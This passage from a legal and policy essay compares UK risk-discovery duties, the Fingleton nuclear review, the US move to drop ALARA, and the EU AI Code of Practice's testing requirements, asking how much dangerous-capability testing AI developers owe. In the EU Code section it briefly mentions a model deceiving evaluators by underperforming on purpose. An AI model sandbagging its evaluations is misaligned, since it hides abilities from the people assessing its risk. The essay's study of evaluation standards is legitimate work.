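Section 6 is probably better read as not applying gross disproportion directly to the duty to discover risks. A court would be unlikely to require a manufacturer to do research for ever, and the word "necessary" allows it to set a limit. Section 6(10) also limits the duty by excluding dangers that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but this limit is weaker than it seems because what a manufacturer can foresee depends partly on how much research it has done.

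### "Suitable and sufficient"

*The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* give employers a broader duty to look for risks. Regulation 3 requires every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient assessment" of the risks to its employees and of the risks its business creates for other people. This duty also omits the phrase "reasonably practicable". The stated purpose of the assessment is to identify the measures the employer needs to take to comply with the law, so on a natural reading an assessment is sufficient when the employer can use it to decide which measures those are.

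In *Allison v London Underground* (2008), the Court of Appeal considered how far an employer must go to identify hazards. A Tube driver had sued over an injury from holding the train's control handle, and London Underground had not realised that the way drivers held it was a problem. Lady Justice Smith held that an employer ought to have known whatever it would have learned from a suitable and sufficient risk assessment. In a passage quoted by the law firm Thompsons, she described risk assessments as "a blueprint for action" and complained that judges had paid them too little attention. According to an account on the legal site Mondaq, the company should have asked an ergonomist and then taught its drivers a safer grip. Litigation Letter's *Statutory duty to employee is higher than at common law* concluded more generally that employers have a duty to investigate the risks in their operations,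 with professional advice where necessary.

Smith later ruled on factory noise in *Baker*, where her decision was overturned partly because she had expected employers to take expert advice and calculate a risk. The two cases are easier to reconcile than they look, because *Baker* was about what employers should have done in the 1970s and 1980s, before the 1999 Regulations existed. An employer today has an express duty to assess its risks, so it would find it harder to argue that it wasn't expected to investigate.

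The UK Supreme Court supported this approach in *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP*, a Scottish case about a home carer who slipped on an icy path on her way to a client. Reed and Hodge (2016) called this an "accident of an everyday kind". In its summary of the decision, the court described the duty to assess a risk as "logically anterior" to deciding which precautions to take. The employer knew that its carers had such accidents every year and that the consequences could be serious, which was enough to require further inquiry. The fuel leaks on the Nimrods seem to meet the same standard easily.

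In *Parr v Gravatom* (2007), however, the Court of Appeal held that a claimant cannot win compensation just by showing that the employer did not do a proper assessment. *Health and Safety* (Hungerford-Welch, 2008) explains that if the employer had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, the missing assessment did not cause the injury. This fits the economics of testing, where information has value only if it would have changed what somebody did.

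None of these decisions applies a disproportion factor to the search for hazards. The question in *Allison* is instead what a competent investigation would have revealed. That question is workable when an ergonomist can see the problem by looking at a handle, but it is much harder to answer for a new AI model, because competent testers may disagree about which methods to try and may get different results. A court could still use it against a developer that had skipped something most testers consider basic.

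### Could section 6 apply to an AI model?

What follows is legal argument about how the wording might apply, and not settled law.

Section 6 covers "articles for use at work". Pinsent Masons' *Product regulations protecting workers* explains that these are plant designed for people to use at work, or components of such plant, and that "plant" includes any machinery, equipment or appliance. A model that steers a warehouse robot looks like a component of a machine, but one that an accountant consults through a web browser looks more like a service and is hard to call an appliance.

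Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* records that a member of the House of Lords asked the government whether testing regimes existed under section 6(1)(b) for three kinds of AI software: software that controls physical things in the workplace, software that designs articles for use there, and software that supports human decisions affecting health and safety. The government's reply started from the general duty on people who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. The courts, rather than ministers, would ultimately decide how the law applies.

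HSE says it regulates the use of AI where it affects health and safety in the workplaces HSE covers, and in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery and products. According to HSE's statement on its remit, such uses need a risk assessment and reasonably practicable controls, including against cyber security threats. This mainly concerns accidents at work, such as a robot hitting someone. Under HSE's guidance on supplying products, section 6 applies only where more specific product safety law does not, so other rules may apply instead to much of the machinery that contains AI.

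The greater difficulty is who the section protects. A supplier must make an article safe when "a person at work" is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it. That duty might cover a bystander hurt while an employee is using the article, but it almost certainly would not cover someone harmed by a terrorist who used a model at home.

The research duty is worded more broadly. Section 6(2) refers to "any risks to health or safety" that an article may give rise to, without specifying who must be using it. Parliament later limited the matching duty for substances to the times when people are using, storing or transporting them at work, but it did not change the duty for articles. A lawyer could argue, at a stretch, that the maker of a workplace AI model must therefore research every risk the model creates, including risks to strangers. But section 6 has separate provisions for fairground equipment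 that expressly mention the public, which suggests that Parliament mentioned the public when it wanted suppliers to protect people outside work.

If the section did apply, one amendment and one exception would also matter. The section originally required an article to be safe "when properly used", which would have given an AI developer an easy defence against claims about misuse, but those words have been removed. A supplier can still escape part of its duty if the customer promises in writing to take specified steps that are sufficient to make the article safe. An ordinary acceptable-use policy would probably not qualify, because a promise not to commit crimes does not make a model safe if the user breaks that promise.

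Suppliers may also rely on other people's tests where that is reasonable. A company that sells a scheduling tool built on somebody else's model could hardly be expected to repeat the developer's tests for biological weapons. But if the company gave the model a command line and trained it further on hacking, the developer would have tested a different system. A supplier relying on someone else's tests must presumably at least read the results, which QinetiQ did not do.

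The 1999 Regulations apply to an AI developer whether or not its model counts as an article, because the developer is an employer. They require it to assess risks to outsiders "arising out of or in connection with" the conduct of its business, which includes releasing a model. But the assessment is meant to identify what the employer must do to comply with its other legal duties. If section 3 of the Act does not make a developer responsible for what criminals do with its model, the Regulations may not require it to assess that risk.

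## The 2025 nuclear review: the case for dropping gross disproportion

The Nimrod's analysts stopped looking too soon, but Britain's nuclear industry complains that the same duty makes companies keep adding precautions and paperwork long after a risk has become tiny. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation, which the economist John Fingleton later led. Its final report that November made 47 recommendations, including replacing the gross disproportion test through legislation.

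Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He blamed regulators, indecisive ministers and weak commercial incentives. He thought the ALARP framework could work very well, but complained that companies and inspectors had come to concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". He said he did not intend to weaken nuclear safety.

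Fingleton argues in part that the duty covers the harm a reactor might do but not the harm from failing to build it. One reactor at Hinkley Point C, the station under construction in Somerset, could generate about 12 terawatt hours a year and avoid up to 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from gas. Burning gas also damages health. An inspector deciding whether a reactor needs another filter can't take any of this into account, so Fingleton wanted ministers to consider it when they decide how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

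### Where the 0.02 millisievert objective comes from

His main example is ONR's objective of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year for the radiation dose to a nuclear site's neighbours in normal operation. This is a Basic Safety Objective, the level below which inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements.

ONR gets the figure from two others. HSE treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. The linear no-threshold model, the international standard for estimating radiation risk, assumes that every dose carries some risk and that doubling the dose doubles it. In this model, each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5% to a person's chance of dying from cancer. So the objective is

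0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv a year.

Fingleton compared this with the radiation people receive anyway:

| Dose | mSv | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's objective for people off the site, per year | 0.02 | 1 |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 | 4 |
| Highest recommended planning figure for one source, per year | 0.3 | 15 |
| Legal limit for the public, per year | 1 | 50 |
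| Average person in the UK, per year | 2.7 | 135 |
| Average person in Cornwall, per year | 8.3 | 415 |

Nearly all of the average person's radiation dose comes from natural sources and medical procedures. People in Cornwall get a higher dose because of radon, a radioactive gas that occurs naturally there. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, calls it a "double standard" that regulators control planned doses from human activity, however small, while nobody controls the doses people get from food or flying.

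The comparison proves less than it seems to, though it makes the objective look absurd. By the same model, the average dose of 2.7 mSv carries a risk of death of about 1 in 7,400 a year. That is higher than the 1 in 10,000 that HSE sets as the most an industry may impose on the public, yet nobody concludes from this that a power station may double its neighbours' dose. An extra 0.02 mSv adds the same risk in Cornwall as anywhere else. The comparison does show that people routinely accept much larger doses without thinking about it, and that nobody could ever detect the effect of such a small one.

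The model is also least certain at very low doses. Some critics believe radiation does no harm below a certain dose, though Fingleton did not ask Britain to abandon the model.

Defenders of the objective reply that it only tells inspectors when to stop. Fingleton answered that ONR's principles describe the objectives as reflecting modern standards and expectations, so companies and inspectors treat them as targets. He had good evidence that the objectives can become stricter over time. When inspectors revised the principles in 2006, they lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk from a given dose had hardly changed.

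### A lifting limit and some air filters

Two further examples come from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Hitachi-GE submitted it for generic design assessment, in which British regulators examine a reactor design before anyone chooses to build it at a particular site.

The design put the pool for used fuel on the operating deck, as is standard for boiling water reactors. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B as relevant good practice, although Sizewell B is a fundamentally different kind of reactor. An inspector suggested alternatives, including a second lifting system, ramps and major changes to the building. One ramp would have needed a 230-metre structure, which would in effect have meant redesigning the whole site. Some of the alternatives would have increased the risk. The regulators eventually accepted the original design, after the argument had taken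 a good deal of time and money.

In the second case the company gave way and added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. According to Fingleton, this expensive change reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

If he meant the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters saved each neighbour at most 0.0001 mSv a year. If 10,000 people each avoided that dose for 60 years, the filters would prevent 0.003 deaths under the linear model. At £4 million for each cancer death prevented, twice the usual £2 million, the benefit is £12,000. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would not have had to spend more than £120,000, and the factor should be much closer to 1 at such a low risk. Filters for two systems in a nuclear plant would almost certainly cost more than £120,000.

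Neither case is a good argument against the gross disproportion test. The company could have refused the filters under existing law, and Fingleton himself described the alternatives to the fuel pool as "grossly disproportionate". The problem was that people did not apply the test, or applied it only after a long dispute. Fingleton found that companies often calculate how much a measure reduces risk but seldom compare this with its cost, and he recommended that they use cost-benefit analysis more.

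### The ratchet

According to Fingleton, companies pay for filters they could lawfully refuse because they expect arguing with the regulator to cost more than doing what it seems to want.

Suppose an inspector questions whether a new plant needs a second alarm. The alarm would cost £2 million and prevent £50,000 of expected harm, so the cost is 40 times the benefit and the company would be entitled to refuse. But preparing the argument would take £1 million of specialists' time and delay the project by four months, at £1 million a month. Even if the company were certain to win, it would spend £5 million to save £2 million, so it fits the alarm.

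The most recently approved plant now has two alarms. An inspector may cite this as relevant good practice and require the designers of the next plant to explain why theirs has only one. If they give in too, two alarms become normal and the next argument is about a third. Standards can rise like this indefinitely without anyone believing that the extra alarms are worth the money.

HSE's rule that a high standard does not become compulsory just because a few firms adopt it ought to prevent this. But Fingleton found that companies and inspectors often treat good practice as mandatory, and some people in the industry even call it "regulatory" good practice by mistake. Several things make companies less willing to resist. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, which weakens the incentive to control costs. Newcomers worry about their reputation with the regulator, and some companies lack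 the experts to make their own case. Suppliers then make cautious guesses about what inspectors will want and build them into their designs. Inspectors are sometimes happy to tell a company that its proposal isn't good enough without telling it what would be.

Companies that do resist can win under the present law. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

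### Recommendations 6 and 8

Fingleton wanted to change the law as well as people's habits. His Recommendation 6 was that the government, rather than the regulators, should define what level of nuclear risk is tolerable. The government would consider the modern state of the industry and society's demand for energy, decommissioning and defence, and would review the definition periodically. Ministers would then formally direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The direction would also cover ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", the equivalent principle in international radiation protection.

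At present the ALARP duty covers even tiny risks. Under the direction, regulators would start by assuming that a company with such a risk had done enough. Fingleton considered going further with a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would always count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that a regulator could rebut. The practical difference between the two would depend on what counts as a compelling reason to rebut it, which he left open.

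Recommendation 8 deals with gross disproportion. Fingleton thought the case law was inconsistent, citing Lord Mance's remark among other judgments, and noted that other countries do not use the test. He proposed regulations under the 1974 Act that would ask instead what is proportionate, based on "a multi-faceted consideration of the level of risk". There would be six criteria:

- (a) the nature of the hazard
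- (b) how likely it is to occur
- (c) the scale of the possible impact, meaning how badly it could harm people and how many it might foreseeably affect
- (d) the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- (e) any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator
- (f) whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, either altogether, to a particular extent or in a particular way

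The first four are familiar from *Edwards* and the guidance that followed it. The last is close to the wording of the Compensation Act 2006, which lets courts consider the same thing in negligence claims. But the list is unweighted and does not settle what happens when the cost somewhat exceeds the benefit, which is the situation the gross disproportion test is for. Fingleton also wanted HSE's 2001 guide, which is deliberately biased towards safety, to "err on the side of proportionality". That phrase is unclear, because a decision that aims at proportionality can err in either direction.

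A harder case than the filters is a site that gives 1,000 neighbours 0.3 mSv a year each, which a new treatment system would reduce to 0.02 mSv. The system costs £10 million and would prevent 0.84 deaths over 60 years, a benefit worth about £3.4 million at £4 million per death. The disproportion factor for this level of risk would be about 4 on the sliding scale from the Sizewell discussion, so the owner would have to spend up to £13 million and must install the system. The owner could refuse under a plain comparison of costs and benefits. Either answer seems possible under the six criteria.

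### The case for keeping the test

In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex criticise the whole reform. They think the government is pursuing deregulation on the basis of assumption rather than evidence, playing down safety risks and denying that there are any trade-offs. They also complain that it never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. This matters for Fingleton's argument about emissions, because delaying a reactor would add much less to emissions if wind farms could replace the same gas sooner.

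A narrower objection is that the dispute over 0.02 mSv concerns routine emissions, which a site can measure, while gross disproportion also applies to rare, severe accidents. Estimates for such accidents may be wrong by a factor of ten, so a safety margin is better justified there. Fingleton accepted that some of ONR's other targets reflect the scale of the hazard and public concern about it, but Recommendation 8 would remove the margin for accidents as well as for routine doses.

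Dropping the test could also affect people outside the nuclear industry. The 1974 Act covers building sites, warehouses and hospitals, but Fingleton's evidence of excessive caution comes from one unusual industry. Trade unions have an obvious reason to object if roofing firms get a weaker duty because nuclear firms bought unnecessary filters. The government has promised to consult unions and to ensure that any change does not reduce protection for workers or the public. The promise to maintain protection is hard to reconcile with abolishing the test, because in the treatment system example a plain balance would drop a precaution that the law now requires. The government could keep its promise by writing a safety margin into the new definition, but that would keep gross disproportion under another name.

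Public lawyers also worry that a minister could change the standard by rewriting guidance, because criterion (e) would make ministers' guidance part of the legal test. There may be a challenge, too, over whether ministers can use regulations to narrow duties that Parliament put in an Act.

The regulator's independence is a related problem. On 26 November 2025, Starmer issued a "strategic steer" telling regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping their individual decisions independent. *Fingleton Review Comment*, from the think tank Policy Exchange, calls this a novel approach to regulating nuclear power. A regulator can only use its powers for the purposes Parliament gave it, and the government has since accepted that ONR cannot yet consider the wider social benefits of nuclear power. Until Parliament changes the law, an inspector who waived a precaution for economic growth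 would risk having a court overturn the decision.

### What has happened since

The first and mildest reform was a set of principles for applying ALARP, which the government, the regulators and the industry published jointly on the day of the steer. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) creates no new requirements. It asks both sides to agree early on when "enough evidence is enough", to accept rough estimates where these will do, and to watch for cautious assumptions piling up. It also advises that the effort spent showing that a risk is ALARP should be proportionate to the risk. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation*, ONR replied that it had long worked this way, and set up a policy team to clear up misunderstandings about good practice.

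The UK government gave its full response in March 2026, in *Building our nuclear nation*. It agreed that 0.02 mSv was "overly conservative" but ruled out changing the linear model, the legal dose limits or HSE's general tolerability framework. An expert panel would examine only how the nuclear industry applies that framework, and would consider whether to adopt the presumption in Recommendation 6.

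In Recommendation 8, Fingleton proposed dropping "grossly disproportionate". The UK government took a less radical approach, promising to define the term in law, "having regard to" his suggestions. Its response also described the existing test backwards, as if employers could refuse a precaution when its benefit was grossly disproportionate to its cost. This is presumably a drafting slip, but it is unfortunate because the government was promising to make the law clearer.

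By early December 2026, progress was uneven:

| Step | Promised for | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's statement on tolerable risk | June 2026 | Deadline missed |
| Consultation on the legal definition | Summer 2026 | No sign of it in the regulators' September progress reports |
| Final legal definition | End of 2026 | Very unlikely to be on time |
| ONR's policy on good practice | No separate date | Published in September |
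| ONR's revised Safety Assessment Principles | December 2026 | Consultation closed, final version due |
| All reforms | End of 2027 | Depends on Parliament |

On 30 September, Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The same report said the risk definitions were overdue, which is consistent with the panel missing its June deadline. It is unclear whether the panel has reported since. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes the progress update that ONR and the Environment Agency gave the Chancellor in September. The two regulators mentioned revised guidance on safety cases and better coordination between regulators, but not the panel's findings or the new legal definition.

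Because of the delay, ONR consulted the public on its draft Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance inspectors use to judge safety cases, while the definitions behind them were still overdue. Ministers wanted ONR to use the panel's conclusions when it revised the principles. The consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

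ONR's new policy on relevant good practice addresses the ratchet more directly. It emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law doesn't prescribe, and it allows inspectors to draw on other industries. The policy may help, but companies were already allowed to depart from good practice, and many were afraid to.

The larger structural changes need an Act of Parliament, and the government plans a Nuclear Regulation Bill. It has promised to let ONR consider climate, growth and national security, and to create a commission that settles disputes between regulators. Ministers intend to define gross disproportion in law through regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act, which they can make without the bill.

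In November, industry leaders and regulators sent the Chancellor a joint reply about excessive risk aversion. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026) calls it the first time the two groups have responded collectively to the demand for reform. Their cooperation may speed up reform, though one of Fingleton's complaints was that there is too little tension between regulators and the companies they regulate.

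### The American proposal

The United States may go further. On 1 July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing ALARA from its radiation rules after about 50 years. According to the American Institute of Physics, an executive order from President Trump in May 2025 had told the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear model, which the order said lacked a sound scientific basis.

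The NRC (2026) proposes to keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public. Below those limits, it would replace the instruction to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable with a "less-subjective, graded approach". Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) adds that the proposal would raise the dose limits for effluent and that companies could keep their present programmes.

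*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes a supporter and a critic of the change. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, said that ALARA had forced companies into ever stricter measures and that people disagree about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the principle had kept doses very low, and that the NRC's own models suggest that low doses do harm.

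Lyman has a point, because the NRC decided to keep the linear model. The American limit for workers is 50 mSv a year, two and a half times the British one. Under the linear model, each year at that limit would give a worker a 1 in 400 chance of dying from the exposure. HSE treats anything above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable. Few workers get near the limit now, partly because of ALARA. Whether that continues will depend on how demanding the graded approach turns out to be.

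### Too much testing and too little

A duty to test AI models could also ratchet upward. Suppose one developer gives its model 200 attempts at each hacking task, and a regulator accepts this. A competitor runs 400 to avoid an argument, and 400 becomes normal. Nobody objects, because the extra attempts cost a few thousand pounds, whereas a dispute about them might delay a release by weeks. After several rounds, developers are running thousands of attempts at tasks that no longer reveal anything, and their staff have less time to design better tests.

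Some growth in testing would be justified, because a new AI model may well be more dangerous than the last one. Fingleton objected to standards that rise without a clear link to increased risk. A regulator could require more testing when a model is more capable or when people have found a new way to misuse such models, but not merely because a competitor's test report is longer. It would also need a way to retire old tests, and a rule like the offshore industry's ban on removing precautions would make that difficult.

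A safe harbour has the opposite fault, which would be worse for AI than for radiation. A nuclear site can measure what it releases and calculate the dose to its neighbours. An AI developer estimates the risk largely from the tests themselves, so the developer could reach a safe harbour of one in a million by running a few weak tests. The advice in *Ways of Working* to keep effort in proportion to the risk has the same weakness, as the Nimrod's safety case showed.

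A regulator could instead define the safe harbour by the work done, for example 300 attempts at each task, with tools, and one round of further training. The developer would know when it could stop and would gain nothing from an optimistic estimate. But it could stop after 300 failures even if the last 20 had each come within one step of success.

The rebuttable presumption in Recommendation 6 would deal with this better than a fixed rule. The specified tests would count as enough unless there was a strong reason to doubt them, and the regulator could publish a list of such reasons in advance. The list should include near misses and cases where an outside team gets much better results from the same model. Without a list, developers would have to guess what the regulator might object to, and they would probably pay for the extra work, as the reactor designers did.

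## The EU code of practice: how current AI rules set testing effort

The main AI rules now in force do not use gross disproportion to decide how much testing a developer must do. The most detailed alternative comes from the European Union, where Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities. Most of the detail on testing is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted.

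Signing the Code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The European Commission says developers can rely on the chapter to comply with the Act, but according to the Code's stated objectives, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same duty under Article 55 and must show compliance another way.

The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request information, demand access to a model or have one recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duty began get another year, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of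 Practice* by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

### What the Code asks of testers

The Code's appendix on model evaluations requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving them, for example by underperforming on purpose. The appendix suggests giving the model more computing time, better tools, better prompts and further training.

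A duty to minimise, taken literally, never ends, because one more attempt always makes testers slightly less likely to miss a dangerous capability. The appendix therefore adds two minimum requirements. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must test it the way customers will probably use it. If a company plans to sell a model as a coding assistant with a command line, its testers must try it with one.

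The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. This is stricter than the British standard of relevant good practice. A better method at one leading company may quickly become the minimum for every company, so the nuclear industry's ratchet could easily recur.

The standard mostly covers techniques, though, and gives less guidance on quantity. A developer could use every modern technique and still make only ten attempts at each task. The Code mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of a valid evaluation but gives no number. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies reported with what the appendix requires. It notes that Anthropic based some of its reported weapons-related results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five attempts per question.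 If a model can answer a question correctly 1% of the time, five attempts have only about a 5% chance of producing a correct answer, although a large set of questions gives testers more chances to notice a hidden ability.

The appendix is more specific about resources. It calls a testing period of at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. They should also get enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and they need engineers to look for software bugs that lower the scores. Testers can show their expertise with, for example, a PhD or three years' work in a relevant field.

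Outside evaluators must also test the model, with similar time and access, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones after a proper search. This would be a substantial change for some companies, because outside testers have sometimes had less than a week before a release, or no access.

Twenty days is a measure of effort, and the Nimrod's analysts fell short despite having four years. The Code guards against wasted effort partly by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as well as planned tests. It also requires the developer to report how it elicited the model's capabilities and what resources its testers had, and to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An assessor could use these to see whether the model failed because it couldn't do the task or because a tool was broken. But the developer does not have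 to list the further tests it considered, with their costs and likely benefits, the record that would matter most under the British duty.

### The safety margin and the lighter route

A developer must also leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, improvements after the tests and the accuracy of similar past assessments.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its last three models each scored about 15 percentage points higher once outsiders had built better tools for them. A new model that scores 40% should then count as dangerous, because better tools would probably take it to 55%. If the developer used those better tools in its own tests, it could justify a smaller margin. A developer that tests weakly, and so knows less about its model, therefore has to add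 safeguards sooner. However, the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so a developer can avoid much of this effect by choosing a small one.

Some models don't need the full process. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than an accepted reference model on light benchmarks, creates no materially different route to harm and has no known features that would materially increase the risk. Models on the market before the Code was published can serve as references without having gone through the full process, if the developer knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption is sensible for a small model that resembles an older one, but it is of little use for a model more capable than any before it.

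The Code also allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. For instance, a model that cannot answer school chemistry questions will not design a new nerve agent. For a leading model in 2026, a few failed tests would rarely be conclusive.

### Companies' own rules and American law

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and for a sixfold buffer, according to the history at the end of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The buffer was meant to ensure that a model could grow considerably before it reached a dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these numbers with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could confidently predict the right buffer.

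Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the version of 8 July 2026 mentions elicitation only in its history. The company now promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. In under three years, Anthropic's standard for testing effort has changed from a number to a comparison with attackers, and then to the company's own judgement. The policy provides for outside reviewers but requires a review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

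The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims for tests that approximate the most a misuser could get out of the model. The company regards any one-time elicitation as a "lower bound" on a model's abilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This is the right way to read a negative result, but it doesn't tell testers when to stop. OpenAI plans to run cheap automated tests often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. An internal advisory group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate framework for complying with Californian and European rules, but the older one remains the foundation.

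Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, relies on early-warning tests. The company sets "alert thresholds" below the level of ability that concerns it, and prepares a response when a model reaches one. This leaves a safety margin, though weak elicitation could keep a model's test results below both levels.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a level of elicitation. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, praises it for "preserving flexibility" in how developers implement their safety measures. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for both state laws and for the EU's rules. In the two states, a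 developer mostly writes its own rule for when to stop testing and is then legally required to follow it.

| Rule | Date | Words that bear on stopping | Main type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | July 2025 | "state-of-the-art"; "match" misuse actors | State of the art, plus parity with attackers |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | "significant effort" | Developer's judgement |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | "lower bound" | Parity with attackers, plus judgement |
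| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | September 2025 | "alert thresholds" | Margin that the developer sets |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | The developer's own framework | Developer's judgement |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | The developer's own framework | Developer's judgement |

The three companies still have to meet the stricter standard in Article 55 for models they offer in Europe, even if their own policies make only vague promises.

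### Two tests under four standards

Suppose a developer has finished its planned tests without finding a dangerous capability, and is considering two more.

The first is a £50,000 round of hacking attempts with better tools. The developer thinks it has a 1% chance of revealing an ability that would otherwise cause £500 million of harm. If the developer would then prevent all of that harm, the expected benefit is £5 million, or 100 times the cost.

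The second is a £3 million programme of further training to see whether the model can learn a specialised kind of fraud. It also has a 1% chance of finding something, but the harm at stake is only £10 million. The expected benefit is £100,000, a thirtieth of the cost. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to run the hacking round and could refuse the fraud programme.

| Standard | Must it run the £50,000 hacking round? | Must it run the £3 million fraud programme? |
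|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Yes, if the method is at the forefront of testing | Yes, on the same condition |
| Parity with a plausible attacker | Yes, if attackers could do as much | Yes, if attackers could do as much |
| Fixed margin | Only if the budget or buffer calls for it | Only if the budget or buffer calls for it |
| Developer's judgement | The developer decides | The developer decides |
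| Gross disproportion, factor 10 | Yes | No |

The **state of the art** standard works best when somebody has already published a good method. A developer then can't ignore a cheap improvement merely because its own staff didn't think of it. The standard is less useful for a cheap test that nobody has tried, even if the stakes are enormous. It also gives no reason to skip an expensive test when the stakes are low, because the forefront of research doesn't depend on how much harm a particular model could do.

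**Parity with attackers** focuses testing on what matters, which is what other people will get out of the model. The tests it requires are usually cheap, because attackers must be able to afford them too. But the standard depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. For computer security, the Code describes an attacker with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. It does not similarly describe the people whose elicitation abilities the testers must match.

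If the developer borrowed that description, it could skip the £3 million fraud programme because the attackers could not afford it. Skipping the programme is correct, but the attackers' budget is the wrong reason. By the same reasoning, the developer could skip a £3 million test of whether its model helps with a biological weapon, even if the expected benefit were £300 million. If it assumed the attacker was a rich government, it would have to run both.

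Attackers also outnumber testers, so a developer that only matches a typical attacker's effort may miss something that attackers as a group will almost certainly find. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes as many attempts as one amateur, say 100, has about a 1% chance of seeing a success. If 1,000 amateurs each make 100 attempts after release, about ten of them will succeed.

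**A fixed margin** is easier to check. If Anthropic's old figure is read as 1% of the computing cost of training, a model that cost £100 million to train would get £1 million of elicitation, enough for 20 rounds like the hacking one. The developer could refuse a 21st round even if it was still worth 100 times its cost. A £500 million model would get £5 million, enough to pay for the fraud programme even if little was at stake. The budget depends on the size of the model, which is only a rough guide to the harm it could do.

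A fixed timetable can also make tests worse. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) counts a set of evaluations that finished three days late as a failure to follow its original rules, although the testers had used the extra time to improve elicitation. To avoid rushed work, the company then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

**Developer's judgement** is the only one of the four that can take everything into account, including cost. It should handle the fraud programme well, since no company wants to waste £3 million. It is less reliable for the hacking round, because the company pays for the test and loses time to competitors, while most of the harm from a missed ability would fall on other people. A developer that cared only about its own losses, and expected to bear 1% of the harm, would value the hacking round at £50,000, exactly what it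 costs, so any delay to the release would lead it to skip the round.

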